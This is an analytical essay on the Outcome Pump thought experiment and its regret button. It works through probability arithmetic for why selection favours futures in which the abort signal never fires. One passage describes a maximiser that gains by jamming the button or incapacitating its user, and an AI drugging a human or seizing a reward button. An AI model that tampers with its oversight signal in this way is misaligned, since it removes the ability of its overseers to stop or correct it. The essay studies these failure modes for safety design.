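# The Outcome Pump's regret button: why a strong optimiser selects against its own abort signal

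## The Outcome Pump and its Emergency Regret Button

The Outcome Pump is an imaginary device that grants a wish by resetting time until the outcome its user described occurs. It has no mind and doesn't understand language. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced it in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) to show how much of what people want is left out when they reduce a wish to a short specification. The device has an Emergency Regret Button, and it almost always undoes any future in which the user presses the button, so in principle nobody should have to live with a result they regret. In the story, the wish comes true disastrously, and the safeguard fails because a falling beam crushes the user before they can press the button.

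### The burning building

The user's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The user is in a wheelchair and cannot go in after her, and nobody is near enough to hear a call for help. But the user has an Outcome Pump in a pocket.

Since the device doesn't take instructions in English, the user has to define the wish using what its sensors can measure. It has 3D scanners for the immediate surroundings and some pattern-matching tools. The user holds up a photograph of the mother's head and shoulders, lets the device match it to the woman inside the building, and extends the selection to the rest of her body. The user then defines the wish by the mother's distance from the centre of the building. The greater the distance, the less likely the device is to reset time. The user presses Enter and looks around for a fire engine or a strong passer-by who might carry the mother out.

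Instead the gas main under the building explodes. The blast throws the mother's shattered body high into the air and rapidly increases her distance from the building's former centre, which scores very well on the measure the user entered.

The regret button should cover this case. Every wish has a built-in rule that gives a press of the button what Yudkowsky calls "a temporal reset probability of nearly 1". The user has never had to think about the rule and has no memory of pressing the button. As the user starts to reach for it, wondering what good it could do now, a burning beam falls from the sky and crushes them.

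Yudkowsky gives the button one paragraph of the essay and does not analyse it. His argument is about the wish. If the user learns from the explosion and forbids scattering the building's materials over too large a volume, the mother might instead fall from a second-storey window and break her neck. The user could add a clause to rule out the fall, and another for whatever came next, but the list has no natural end, because the user is trying to judge in advance every path that events might take. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

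The regret button lets the user object after seeing what has happened, so nobody has to list dangers such as the gas main or the window in advance. But the specification includes only whether someone pressed the button, not the user's unwritten values. The device therefore treats a user who is horrified but unable to move the same as one who is delighted.

### How resets change the odds

The user's wish takes the form of a future function, a rule that gives each possible future its reset probability, the chance that the device will undo that future. Suppose a future has probability *p* before the device does anything, and reset probability *r*. On any one run of events, the chance that this future happens and the device lets it stand is

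*p* × (1 − *r*).

If the device rejects a future, time returns to the same starting point and the run begins again with the same odds. The chance that a given future finally stands is therefore its *p* × (1 − *r*) divided by the sum of *p* × (1 − *r*) over all possible futures. This chance depends on the base distribution, which is how likely each future was before any selection, and the future function, which scales those likelihoods up or down relative to one another.

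Yudkowsky gives the example of a coin toss with a reset probability of 99% for heads and 1% for tails. The coin is fair, so the chance that a run lands heads and is not reset is 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.005, while the chance for tails is 0.5 × 0.99, or 0.495. Even odds therefore become 99 to 1 in favour of tails, as he states, although the device does not touch the coin. On average it takes two runs to produce a result that is not reset.

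The Outcome Pump favours one future over another according to the ratio of their chances of escaping a reset, so the absolute size of a reset probability can mislead. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a mysterious machine spits out money and the user wants as much as possible. A payout of $10 has a reset probability of 99.999999% and a payout of $100 has one of 99.99999%. On any single run, either payout would almost certainly trigger a reset. But the $100 payout has a one in ten million chance of escaping it and the $10 payout has a one in a hundred million chance, so the device multiplies the odds in favour of $100 by ten. If the two payouts were equally likely to begin with and nothing else could happen, it would take about eighteen million runs on average to reach one that wasn't reset, and the user would experience only that run.

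A reset probability of "nearly 1" likewise suppresses presses of the regret button only if it is closer to 1 than the reset probabilities of the other possible futures. Suppose a press had the coin example's 99% reset probability, and the alternative had that of the money machine's $100 outcome. The press would keep a hundred thousand times as large a share of its original probability, so the device would favour futures in which the button is pressed. Yudkowsky's description avoids this problem by giving a press a "huge negative value" under every future function.

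In Yudkowsky's invented world, a future that contains a reset is inconsistent and so never happens. This means that no versions of the user live and then vanish, as talk of runs and resets might suggest. Among readers who discussed the essay years later, one described the device as a machine that reruns events until the outcome satisfies the wish, and another as a machine that conditions the course of the universe on the reset rule. The two descriptions give the same final odds. One commenter proposed a version without time travel, made of sensors, a program that judges whether the wish has come true, a source of quantum noise, and a bomb that would destroy everything the user could ever reach if the wish had failed. If every quantum possibility occurs in some branch of the world, the users of that machine go on living only in branches where they got their wish. Each version works by removing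 futures and doesn't need to push events towards the wish.

### Why nobody remembers pressing the button

Any user able to look back will almost certainly remember no press of the button, because nearly every course of events that contains a press ends in a reset, which erases the user's memory along with everything else. On the physicists' account, there was never a press to remember. *Value is complex and fragile* (2012) retells the story differently and describes a button that the user presses, sees work and learns from.

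The owner will have no memory of pressing the regret button however well or badly the device grants wishes, so the lack of such a memory is not evidence that the device is safe. The memory would be missing if the device granted every wish well, and also if its disasters always left the owner unable to press the button. The owner may have other evidence, such as a memory of lying injured in the rubble left by an earlier wish, with the button out of reach.

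### Why the explosion and the beam come together

The filter makes the beam more than a second piece of bad luck, because it lowers the proportion of explosions in which a bystander survives long enough to reach the button. Explosions throw beams about even without the device, but one would expect a bystander to survive that long in most explosions of this kind.

The futures in which the gas main explodes fall into two groups. In one, the user sees what has happened and presses the button, and the device undoes nearly all of these futures. In the other, the user doesn't press it, for whatever reason, so the built-in rule leaves these futures alone. Whether they survive depends only on the rest of the future function, which rewards distance, and the explosion throws the body a long way. The explosions that remain after selection are therefore mostly ones in which nobody pressed the button.

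Suppose, using the coin's figures for illustration, that the user would press the button after half of all explosions, and that the device resets 99% of the futures with a press and 1% of those without. Among the explosions that are not reset, those without a press then outnumber those with one by 99 to 1, just as in the coin example. Yudkowsky's button has a reset probability even closer to 1, so the imbalance would be greater. Even if a more dependable user pressed after almost every explosion, a reset probability close enough to 1 would leave fewer explosions with a press than without.

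The regret button makes explosions rarer overall. Each explosion it removes leaves more probability for ordinary rescues, in which a firefighter brings the mother out and the user has nothing to regret. But it removes only explosions that leave the user well enough to object, so any explosion that still happens is likely to come with something that kept the user from pressing the button.

Something other than a falling beam could keep the user from pressing the button. The user might faint, drop the device, or have a hand pinned under the wheelchair. The user might also decide that it is too late, a thought that occurs to them in the story. Each of these futures passes the filter just as the beam does, because the rule depends only on whether the button is pressed. A writer has good reason to choose the beam, but the filter itself does not favour violent outcomes. Which outcome is most common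 depends on the base distribution, meaning how often people near an explosion faint or give up compared with how often a beam hits them.

No force travels backwards in time to make the beam fall, though it can seem that way because the beam falls before the user would have pressed the button. Yudkowsky describes the pattern in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), where he recalls working on an unfinished science fiction story about a process much like the Outcome Pump. If C has to happen, then so does B, which leads to C, and so does A, which leads to B. In the burning building, C is the absence of a press, B might be the user being crushed, and A might be a beam falling on the right trajectory. Histories in which A leads to B and B leads to C are among those that stand, so anyone who examines such a history will find the beam falling at what looks like a suspiciously convenient moment.

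### A device without a motive

The Outcome Pump has no model of the user and does not represent the button as a threat or the beam as a remedy, so it could not have killed the user in order to protect its result. Its sensors and reset rule would work the same way if the user were a coin. In 2024 Yudkowsky added a note that the example is not literally about an artificial intelligence.

It is easy to mistake the Outcome Pump for a hostile agent. In the discussion under the essay, one commenter argued that it was about something "actively interested in subverting" people's wishes, and pointed to its opening quotation, which comes from a project for drafting loophole-free wishes. Another replied that the device has no such interest because, by definition, it only reruns events until the outcome satisfies the rule. The first commenter reread the essay and agreed. Yudkowsky credits the fictional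 process with changing how he thought about intelligence. He writes that a goal is a mentalistic object, and that someone who imagines a goal also imagines an agent that wants something. The process in his story narrowed the range of possible futures without wanting anything.

The failure is harder to guard against because the device has no motive. If it had a plan to disable the user, somebody might find the plan and remove it, or build a device with better intentions. Instead, an inspector would find a correctly working reset mechanism and a rule that strongly penalises regret, exactly as the designers intended. The beam is an ordinary accident that originates outside the machine, and the rule determines which accidents remain after the resets.

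The regret button is an abort condition, meaning an event whose purpose is to stop or undo a process when its result is bad. Alarms and detector warnings are other examples. Unlike a fire alarm on a wall, the regret button is part of the outcome being optimised, so the process that picks the future also filters futures by whether the signal occurs. The falling beam in the story cannot establish how much this matters, because an author can drop a beam wherever the plot requires it. But the arithmetic of the resets does not depend on the plot, and it raises the general question of what the button's fate shows about any abort condition that is itself part of the outcome being optimised.

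## The view that any abort condition inside the outcome is selected against

In the burning building example, the regret button mostly removes disasters that leave the user able to press it. One could generalise this flaw to every abort condition inside the optimised outcome. Whatever the signal depends on, such as a conscious operator or an intact wire, becomes rarer among the disasters that remain.

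### Three explanations for silence

If no press registers, the outcome may be good, the operator may be unable to press, or the button may be broken. Assume that nobody presses after a good outcome. Each of these conditions is then enough to guarantee silence. Write *N* for the event that no press registers, and *E* for any condition that guarantees it. The probability of *E* given *N* is

P(*E*) / P(*N*).

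Since P(*N*) is less than 1, selecting for silence makes *E* more probable, by the same factor for every such condition. If a tenth of granted wishes would have ended in silence without this selection, a good outcome becomes ten times as probable, and so do an incapacitated operator and a broken button. The designers wanted only the good outcome to become more probable, but a rule that depends only on whether the button is pressed raises the probability of all three.

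Statisticians call a closely related pattern "explaining away". Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*, describe it for several causes that contribute independently to one effect. Learning that the effect occurred raises the probability of its causes, and then learning that one of them was at work lowers the probability of the others. A University of Toronto lecture slide, *Explaining away*, credits the idea to Judea Pearl and gives the example of a house that jumps. Either an earthquake or a truck hitting the house could make it jump, so once it has jumped, a report of an earthquake makes the truck less likely, even though the two are unrelated.

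The regret button's silence is a common effect of two possible causes, a wish that went well and an operator who is unconscious. Someone who hears nothing from the operator has some reason to think the wish went well, but loses most of that reason on learning that the operator is unconscious. Cruz and colleagues note that people adjust their probability judgments in this direction, but by less than the causal structure warrants. If the same is true here, people will treat a silent button as good news for longer than they should.

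The burning building is a messier case than the jumping house because the causes of silence are connected from the start. A gas explosion that kills the mother also endangers the user nearby. When a person hears no fire alarm and concludes that there is probably no fire, their beliefs change but the alarm's wiring does not. The Outcome Pump selects the future itself, so conditioning on silence actually makes broken buttons more common in the futures that stand.

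An operator can be "unable to press" the button without being injured. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay imagined a dam bursting a few hundred metres upriver. The water might carry the mother out of the building alive and put out the fire, then destroy a town ten miles downstream. The operator would see a rescued mother and have no reason to press the button.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Before any selection, the mother has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a safe rescue and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a violent ejection from the building. In every other future she stays inside, and the device resets time. After an ejection, the user presses the button in 99% of cases, is incapacitated in 0.9%, and has a broken button in 0.1%. For simplicity, suppose the device always resets after a press and the wish favours neither way of leaving the building.

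Ten million runs would contain about 1,000 safe rescues and 10,000 ejections. Without a regret button, all 11,000 would count as granted wishes, and only 9.1% would be good. With the button, the device resets the 9,900 ejections in which the user presses it. That leaves 1,000 safe rescues, 90 ejections with an incapacitated user and 10 with a broken button, so 90.9% of granted wishes are good.

The button has done most of what its designers wanted, but the user was incapacitated in 90% of the ejections that stand, compared with 0.9% of ejections before selection. Incapacitation has risen from about 0.8% to about 8.2% of all granted wishes.

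If a safe rescue were much rarer, at 1 in 10 million, and everything else stayed the same, ten million runs would contain one safe rescue on average, alongside the same 100 silent ejections. Only about 1% of granted wishes would be good. The user would be incapacitated in about 89% of them, and the button would be broken in about 10%.

A reader of the essay described a similar problem for the Outcome Pump as a whole. The device becomes unreliable once the event the user wants is about as improbable as a false sensor reading, and it hardly works if the event is much less probable than that. In Yudkowsky's story, too, a wish for something too unlikely makes the time machine break down before the wish comes true. The regret button can fail well before that point, because it also depends on the user, who can fail too.

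### The limit set by the missed-regret rate

The missed-regret rate is the share of bad futures, before selection, in which the button is not pressed. It is 1% in the example, and it limits how much any penalty for pressing can achieve.

Let *G* be the original probability of a good future that grants the wish, *B* that of a bad one, and *m* the missed-regret rate. Let *s* be the chance that a future with a press escapes a reset, divided by the chance for an otherwise identical future without one. A fraction *m* of the bad futures contains no press and therefore escapes the penalty. The other 1 − *m* of them contain a press, which scales their weight down by *s*. After selection, the odds of good to bad are

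*G* / (*B* × (*m* + (1 − *m*) × *s*)).

Without the button, the odds of good to bad would be *G*/*B*, so the button multiplies them by 1 / (*m* + (1 − *m*) × *s*). The harshest possible penalty makes *s* zero, so the factor becomes 1/*m*. With a missed-regret rate of 1%, the button can multiply the odds by at most 100. If the user also pressed by mistake after 5% of safe rescues, the maximum would fall to 95.

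With the original example's 1 in 10,000 chance of a safe rescue, making the penalty harsher has the following effect.

| Chance that a press escapes a reset, relative to silence | Factor by which the button multiplies the odds of good to bad | Share of granted wishes that are good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9.2 | 47.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 50.3 | 83.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91.0 | 90.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.0 | 90.8% |
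| Zero | 100 | 90.9% |

The first few increases in the penalty help a great deal. They remove nearly all the ejections in which the user pressed the button, so harsher penalties add little. Raising the penalty also changes the mix of disasters. When a press has a 1 in 10 relative chance of escaping, the user had not pressed the button in about 9% of the ejections that remain. At 1 in 1,000, that share is 91%. The button therefore comes closest to its full protective effect when the user could not have reported almost every remaining disaster.

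The same limit applies when the wish itself favours the bad outcome. In the story, it does, because an explosion throws the mother further than a firefighter would carry her. Suppose the future function favours an ejection over a safe rescue by ten to one. Without the button, the odds of good to bad fall from 1:10 to 1:100. The button can still multiply those odds by 100, making them even, so half the granted wishes would be good.

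Since a harsher penalty cannot raise the limit, anyone who wants more protection has to lower the missed-regret rate. They could make the button sturdier, keep the user further from the danger, allow more time for second thoughts, or add a sensor that triggers a reset whenever the user is incapacitated. If the sensor never failed, only the 10 cases with broken buttons would remain of the original 100 silent ejections, and 99% of granted wishes would be good. But a real sensor would sometimes miss an injured user, and the device would not reset those futures.

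### More operators and more devices

A more practical remedy is to give a second person a button. Suppose either operator can trigger a reset, and each fails to press the button in 1% of bad futures. If their failures are independent, both fail in only 0.01% of bad futures, and the maximum improvement in the odds rises from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10,000.

Two operators near the same burning building are unlikely to fall silent independently. Suppose that a tenth of each operator's silences have a shared cause, such as a blast that knocks them both out. That cause silences both in 0.1% of bad futures. Each operator is also silent for separate reasons in 0.9% of bad futures, and both are silent for separate reasons in about 0.008%. Together they miss about 0.108% of bad futures, nearly eleven times the figure for independent operators, and the limit falls from 10,000 to about 925.

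The second operator is still well worth having, because the share of granted wishes that are good rises from 90.9% to 98.9% at the original chance of a safe rescue. But a third operator exposed to the same blast would add almost nothing, because the shared cause alone would keep the joint missed-regret rate at 0.1%. The limit could not go above 1,000 with any number of such operators.

Selection also makes the shared cause far more common. It silences both operators in one ejection in a thousand before selection, but accounts for more than nine in ten of the ejections that stand. Testing each operator alone would not reveal it, because each would show a 1% failure rate whether or not the two tended to fail together.

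Another reader suggested making the Outcome Pumps themselves redundant. Pumps could work in groups, and if any one failed, the others would reset time. Internal faults would be unlikely to break several pumps at once, but something external could destroy them all, especially if they were close together. The reader wondered whether ten pumps spread around the world, each protecting the others, would "invite a planet killer astronomical threat".

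In one sense they would, because a fire or an earthquake could not destroy pumps on every continent, so anything that silenced all ten would have to act on the scale of the planet. But selection would not make an asteroid likely merely because it passes the filter, since a safe rescue passes too. If an impact starts out vastly less probable than a safe rescue, it remains so among the futures that pass. The asteroid would become a serious concern only if the user wished for something about as improbable as an impact.

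### Samplers and maximisers

The limit of 1/*m* depends on a missed-regret rate fixed before selection begins. A fixed rate makes sense for a sampler, which draws an outcome from those that pass a test, in proportion to their original probability. The Outcome Pump in the worked example is a sampler. It can favour a future in which a beam hits the user, but only to the extent that beams sometimes hit people near explosions.

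A maximiser takes the action with the highest expected score. If it can make the beam fall, the low original probability of such an accident doesn't protect the user. Even if users ordinarily rarely miss a disaster, a plan that includes disabling the user may have a missed-regret rate close to 100%.

Even a small advantage is enough, as some invented scores show. Suppose a violent ejection scores 100, a safe rescue scores 99, and any registered press replaces the score with minus one million. If the button works as it does in the example, an ejection has an expected score of about minus 990,000, so the maximiser chooses the safe rescue. If the maximiser can reliably jam the button without lowering its score, an ejection with a jammed button scores 100, and it chooses that plan because it scores one point more than the safe rescue.

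The penalty can lead the maximiser to interfere with the button even when its plan is harmless. Suppose there is no gas main, so a safe rescue is the only way out, but the user has a 1 in 100,000 chance of pressing the button by mistake afterwards. That risk lowers the expected score by about 10 points, so the maximiser would jam the button if doing so lowered the score by less than that. If the designers made the penalty ten times as large, the risk would lower the expected score by about 100 points, and the maximiser would sacrifice many more points to prevent a press. A harsher penalty eventually stops helping with a sampler, but with a maximiser that can reach the button, it increases the gain from tampering, unless the objective gives the maximiser nothing to gain or lose from a press, a design known as indifference.

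Yudkowsky made a similar point about AI in a later comment under the essay, replying to a reader who had suggested giving an AI a function that correctly scores states of the world. He said that any such function has to exist in some physical form, such as a human pressing a button, and that an AI experimenting with its reward would discover other ways to control the button, such as drugging the human or building a robot to seize the button. In his example a press is a reward, so the AI gains by causing presses, whereas a maximiser with a regret button gains by preventing them. In both cases, the human's judgement affects the score only through the button.

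The Outcome Pump can select more strongly than the sampler in the worked example. If a future function like the one for the money machine is steep enough, it can outweigh large differences in original probability, and the device's choices then resemble a maximiser's. Quantilizers, which were proposed later, are meant to prevent such strong selection by sampling from the better part of a base distribution.

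### What the argument needs

Selection can favour bad outcomes in which nobody presses the button only if a press changes which futures survive. The button must also go unpressed in some bad futures, and the rest of the test must let some of those through. If the wish already excluded every ejection, for instance, no future with an ejection could survive, even if nobody pressed the button.

When these conditions hold, the share of bad outcomes with no press rises from *m* to *m* / (*m* + (1 − *m*) × *s*). This is greater than *m* whenever *m*, the missed-regret rate, is between 0 and 1 and the penalty makes *s* less than 1, so even a weak penalty raises the share. In this sense the view is correct about every abort condition inside the optimised outcome. That includes a detector with no human operator, with the detector's miss rate in place of *m*.

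To conclude that the button gives poor protection, we must also assume that silent disasters are common compared with good outcomes. In the first version of the example, there were 100 silent ejections for every 1,000 safe rescues, and the button worked fairly well. In the second, there were 100 for every one safe rescue. The button and the user were equally reliable in both versions, so how common silent disasters are depends on the wish and the surrounding world, and we can't determine it by inspecting the button.

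A single missed-regret rate also hides differences between disasters, because a worse disaster is likely to leave fewer people able to press the button. One reader of the essay imagined a military plane crashing nearby and its nuclear weapon going off, which would throw the mother's body a long way and kill everyone for miles. Nobody would be left to press the button, so it would not filter out these futures. Since the button removes 99% of the ordinary ejections, nuclear explosions would become a hundred times as common relative to them. Another reader objected that events with small beginnings and enormous consequences are very sparse among the possible outcomes. That may well keep their final probability low, but the button still offers the least protection against the disasters that harm its operator most.

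### Yudkowsky's conclusion about safe wishes

Yudkowsky's conclusion extends beyond the regret button. He divides genies into those that can safely receive the wish "do what I should wish for", those for which no wish is safe, and those that are not very powerful or intelligent. He puts the Outcome Pump in the second group. He argues that to grant a wish safely, a genie must share the values that led the person to make it. Otherwise it may take a path the person would never have considered, because their own values ruled it out before it came to mind.

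The regret button looks like a way around this conclusion. In another reply under the essay, Yudkowsky guessed that specifying the values a system needs would take between a hundred and a billion bits. The button needs only one, pressed or not pressed, and relies on the user's judgement for the rest. A short wish with a regret button could be safe if the missed-regret rate were zero and users recognised every bad outcome in time.

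The missed-regret rate rules that out. Yudkowsky later summarised the essay as an illustration that "crisp physical predicates" fail to capture what people want. A button press is one such predicate. It is much better than distance from a building because it usually follows the user's judgement, but selection gives extra weight to the cases in which it doesn't.

Several readers thought the conclusion too absolute. One found the division into three kinds of genie too black-and-white and expected a continuum, with different combinations of safety and performance. An earlier commenter called the search for a totally safe genie a pipe dream and proposed aiming for a nearly safe one. Another hoped they would use the device if their mother were trapped and there was no other way to get her out. They accepted that the result might be worse than letting her burn, but thought there would at least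 be a chance of a good outcome, and that removing even some of the bad ones might be an improvement.

The arithmetic partly supports them. In the first version of the example, the device raises the mother's chance of a safe rescue from 1 in 10,000 to 90.9%. In return, the user accepts about an 8% chance of being incapacitated, a risk many people would take for a parent. A wish can be worth making even if it isn't safe in Yudkowsky's sense, and the button may be the reason it is worth making. In the second version, the same button leaves the mother with a 1% chance of a safe rescue, and the user is very likely to be incapacitated under a beam.

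A user would have trouble telling which of these situations they were in. They might estimate the missed-regret rate by testing the button and considering how often people near explosions lose consciousness. But they would also need to know how common good outcomes are compared with all the bad ones that satisfy the wish, including bad outcomes they have never thought of. Yudkowsky's user, for example, did not think of the gas main until it exploded.

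## The view that the button fails only under extreme selection

Several readers of the essay think users would rarely face the unfavourable odds, because ordinary rescues are far more common than disasters that silence the user. If they are right, the regret button works well for most wishes and fails only when someone asks for something so unlikely that the device has to select very strongly to produce it.

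### Rescues are more common than explosions

A commenter whom others in the discussion call Thomas made this case most directly. He argued that firefighters bring people out of burning buildings much more often than buildings explode and hurl people out. The Outcome Pump only changes the probabilities of outcomes that were already possible, so it will produce an explosion only if the future function weights explosions heavily enough to overcome that difference. He concluded that the essay is wrong to call every wish unsafe, because only wishes with a very low prior probability are.

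Thomas compared two future functions. The first never resets a future in which the mother is more than 100 metres away in twenty minutes, and resets any other future with probability 0.999. He expected this to save her in most cases. The second requires her to be 100 metres away in five seconds, and resets any other future with probability 0.999999. He thought this might well cause something like an explosion.

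The reset probabilities limit how strongly each function can select. With a maximum reset probability of 0.999, even an unwanted future keeps a thousandth of its original weight. The combined weight of all futures therefore cannot fall much below a thousandth of the original total, and no future can become more than about a thousand times as likely as it was. At 0.999999, the limit is about a million times.

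The previous section's invented numbers show the difference. The mother had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a safe rescue and a 1 in 100,000 chance of an ejection in which nobody presses the button. Suppose the device always resets after a press, and resets with probability 0.999 if she stays inside. She then stays inside 90.1% of the time, gets out safely 9.0% of the time, and dies in an ejection without a press 0.9% of the time. If the reset probability is 0.999999 instead, the chance of a safe rescue rises to 90.1% and the chance of a fatal ejection without a press rises to 9.0%.

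The deadline matters too. To be 100 metres away in five seconds, the mother would have to average 72 kilometres an hour, faster than any firefighter could carry her. The five-second wish has a low prior probability because the deadline rules out nearly every good way of granting it, and a lower reset probability would not make those ways possible.

A wish with a high prior probability can also be unsafe. A wish for the mother to be outside the building by the next day would almost certainly come true, because even if she died, somebody would carry out her body. Yudkowsky anticipates this in a mock wish that rules out "waiting until after the building finishes burning down". Thomas acknowledges that if a rescue was very unlikely to begin with, his twenty-minute wish might end with the mother jumping to her death and someone carrying her away.

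The regret button is most useful in cases like these. When the outcome is a body on a stretcher, the user is unhurt, can see what has happened and can press the button. If a wish is easy to grant badly in an undramatic way, the user can usually object, so the button strengthens Thomas's argument. If the mother had a 1 in 10 chance of a safe rescue, silent ejections would make up only about 1 in 10,000 granted wishes.

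But few people would need an Outcome Pump if a rescue were that likely. Yudkowsky's user uses the device because nobody is near enough to hear a call for help. The wishes people would most want it to grant often have a low prior probability, so Thomas's exception may cover many of the cases that matter.

### Adding clauses to the wish

An earlier commenter defended patching a wish, which Yudkowsky considers hopeless. The commenter agreed that nobody could close every loophole but argued that each added clause makes a bad solution less likely. Once the user has specified enough conditions, such as that the mother must be safe, whole, uninjured, of sound mind and moving slowly, the right solutions would become much more probable than the wrong ones. A nuclear explosion or an alien abduction might still satisfy the wish, but the commenter asked how probable either was compared with firefighters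 turning up.

In the harder version of the invented example, a safe rescue has a chance of 1 in 10 million, and only about 1% of granted wishes are good. If a clause about speed rules out nine in ten of the silent ejections and none of the rescues, the good share rises to 9.1%. A second, equally effective clause would raise it to 50%, and a third to 90.9%. The user can benefit without foreseeing every disaster, because the good share depends on the total probability of the bad outcomes that still pass.

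Each clause also makes the selection stronger, because when fewer futures pass, the device multiplies the probability of every future that still does, including disasters the user has not thought of. Yudkowsky's fall from a second-storey window becomes more likely once the user forbids the explosion. The clause may still help, since the fall may have been much less likely than the explosion to begin with. Whether the commenter's optimism is justified depends on whether a good rescue is more likely than all the unforeseen disasters combined by the time the user runs out of clauses.

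Clauses can also rule out good outcomes. A user who demands that the mother suffer no injury may exclude the most plausible rescue, in which a firefighter brings her out with a burned hand. One reader suggested allowing damage to up to 2% of her skin, bones and internal organs, and noted that things become "very murky" when no outcome can meet every condition.

### Quantilizers

Designers could limit how strongly the device selects instead of improving the wish. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which does this for agents that choose actions. It starts with a base distribution over actions, such as those a person might plausibly take, and ranks the actions by expected score. It keeps the top fraction *q*, measured by base probability, and picks one of those actions at random in proportion to its base probability. If *q* is 1, the quantilizer draws from the whole base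 distribution, and as *q* approaches zero, it behaves more and more like a maximiser.

Because the kept actions had a total probability of *q*, each becomes 1/*q* times as likely and the rest drop to zero. An event with base probability *p* therefore ends up with a probability of at most

*p* / *q*.

The limit holds no matter how highly the event scores, even if nobody recognises the event as dangerous. If the same rule were applied to futures with *q* set to 1 in 1,000, the invented 1 in 100,000 chance of a silent ejection could not rise above 1%. With *q* at 1 in 100,000, the limit is 100%, so it gives no protection.

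Thomas's gentler function has a reset probability of 0.999, which limits any increase to a factor of about a thousand, just as a *q* of 1 in 1,000 does. An Outcome Pump that resets every future that fails its test has no fixed limit, because its *q* is the share of futures that pass. In the easier version of the example, that share is 11 in 100,000, and silent ejections make up 9.1% of the futures that stand. In the harder version, the share is about 1 in 100,000, and silent ejections make up 99%.

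A larger *q* limits the chance of a disaster but does not make a rescue more likely relative to a disaster. In the harder version, with a *q* of 1 in 1,000, a silent ejection has a probability of 1% and a safe rescue only 0.01%, so the mother almost always stays in the fire. The user faces far less danger than with the unrestricted device, but a silent ejection is still a hundred times as likely as a safe rescue.

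Applying the idea to the Outcome Pump also obscures the fact that a quantilizer selects only actions, whereas the pump selects whole histories, including the chance events in them. Suppose a quantilizer could call the fire brigade, shout or wait, and none of these affected the gas main. The chance of a silent ejection would stay at 1 in 100,000 however small *q* became. The pump could raise that chance without anybody touching the gas main, because it discards the histories in which the gas did not explode.

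### When the device breaks first

Yudkowsky's device breaks down if the wish is too unlikely. It can then no longer reset time, so the run in which it broke becomes permanent.

The machine cannot wear out gradually over millions of runs, because each reset restores it along with everything else. A reader of the essay noticed this and suggested that the failure rate would have to be the same from one reset to the next. A breakdown is then just another event that can end the process. If the wish comes true with probability *w* on each run and the machine breaks down with probability *d*, the wish comes true before a breakdown with probability *w* / (*w* + *d*).

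Suppose the machine has a 1 in a million chance of breaking on each run. Without silent ejections, a wish with a 1 in 10 million chance would come true only about one time in eleven, and the machine would break the other ten times. But in the harder version of the example, silent ejections are ten times as common as breakdowns. They would end the process about 90% of the time, the machine would break about 9% of the time, and the mother would get out safely less than 1% of the time. The breakdown limit rules out wishes for extremely unlikely things, but it gives little protection against disasters that are more common than breakdowns.

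A more reliable machine would make this worse, since it would keep resetting for longer. So would linking several pumps to protect one another.

Physicists have a real procedure that selects in the same way, called post-selection. They repeat an experiment and keep only the runs that end in a chosen result, which can make events earlier in those runs look far more common than they usually are. Devin (2013), in *Thermodynamics of Time Machines*, uses the equivalence between post-selection and a hypothetical loop in time to calculate how much such a loop could change the odds. The loop carries one bit of information back to an earlier moment through a channel with error rate *k*. Histories in which the bit returns unchanged get a weight of 1 − *k*, and histories in which an error has to reverse it get a weight of *k*. The loop can therefore multiply the odds of an event by at most

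(1 − *k*) / *k*.

With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the factor is 999. Such a loop would produce an outcome with a probability of 1 in 10 million only about once in 10,000 attempts. In the other attempts, an error in the loop would let a history without that outcome stand. A loop with no errors would have no limit. Devin also finds that *N* loops together act like one with an error rate of *k* to the power *N*. Two loops that each fail 1 time in 1,000 could then multiply the odds by about a million. Linking the pumps would remove the device's own limit in the same way.

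The apparatus can also fail by giving a false result. *A Design for a Quantum Time Machine* (Gray, 1998) describes such a case within Gray's "History Selection" theory, which is not standard quantum mechanics. The device sends photons to two detectors, A and B, and the pattern is supposed to reveal whether someone will later block a path. Every photon goes to B if the path will be clear, but each is equally likely to go to A or B if someone will block it.

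Suppose the user always does the opposite of what the device predicts. If any photon reaches A, the user leaves the path clear, but then no photon could have reached A, so that history has a probability of zero. The only history left is one in which every photon reaches B by chance and the user then blocks the path. With ten photons, that coincidence ordinarily has a probability of 1 in 1,024, but here it happens every time. The theory is useful only as an illustration that once a rule excludes every history in which the apparatus works, the remaining histories are those in which it is wrong.

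Isaac Asimov wrote a series of stories about thiotimoline, a chemical that dissolves before anyone adds water. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay described it as a kind of outcome pump. The chemical has to get wet, so its owner can agree to pour the water only if events turn out well. But a hurricane might soak it instead. This would usually be unlikely, because many easier accidents could spill water on the chemical. To do real damage, the owner would have to lock it in a very strong safe, so that water could get in only by violent means.

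The commenter noticed a plot hole, since the least improbable outcome would be that nobody locked the chemical in the safe. The reader who defended patching made a similar point about the Outcome Pump. If selection applied to the whole of history, the firefighters might already have set out five minutes before the wish, having seen the smoke. More realistically, nobody would ever have discovered the device, because preventing its discovery would be less improbable than granting all the wishes that would follow. Neither can happen if every reset returns the world to the moment the user presses Enter. How far back the selection reaches therefore affects which outcomes are easiest to find.

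### A failsafe that fires at random

In 2013, a commenter suggested adding a keypad, where the user enters a PIN when satisfied, and a random source as a failsafe. The random source would limit how improbable an event the device could cause. It could, for example, have a small chance of firing on each run. If it fired, the device would stop resetting and let that run stand, whatever happened in it.

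Suppose the source fires with probability 1 in 10,000. The table keeps the invented 1 in 100,000 chance of a silent ejection and varies the chance of a safe rescue.

| Chance of a safe rescue on each run | Good share of granted wishes | Process ends in a safe rescue | Process ends in a silent ejection | Failsafe ends the process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.0% | 90.1% | 0.9% | 9.0% |
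| 1 in 10,000 | 90.9% | 47.6% | 4.8% | 47.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50.0% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 83.3% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1.0% | 0.1% | 9.1% | 90.8% |

For the hardest wish, the failsafe cuts the chance of a silent ejection from 99% to about 9% by ending the process about 91% of the time, almost always with the mother still in the fire. It hardly affects wishes that were likely to go well, because a rescue usually comes before the failsafe triggers. The failsafe doesn't change the share of granted wishes that turn out well, so if the hardest wish is granted, there is still a 99% chance that it produced a silent ejection.

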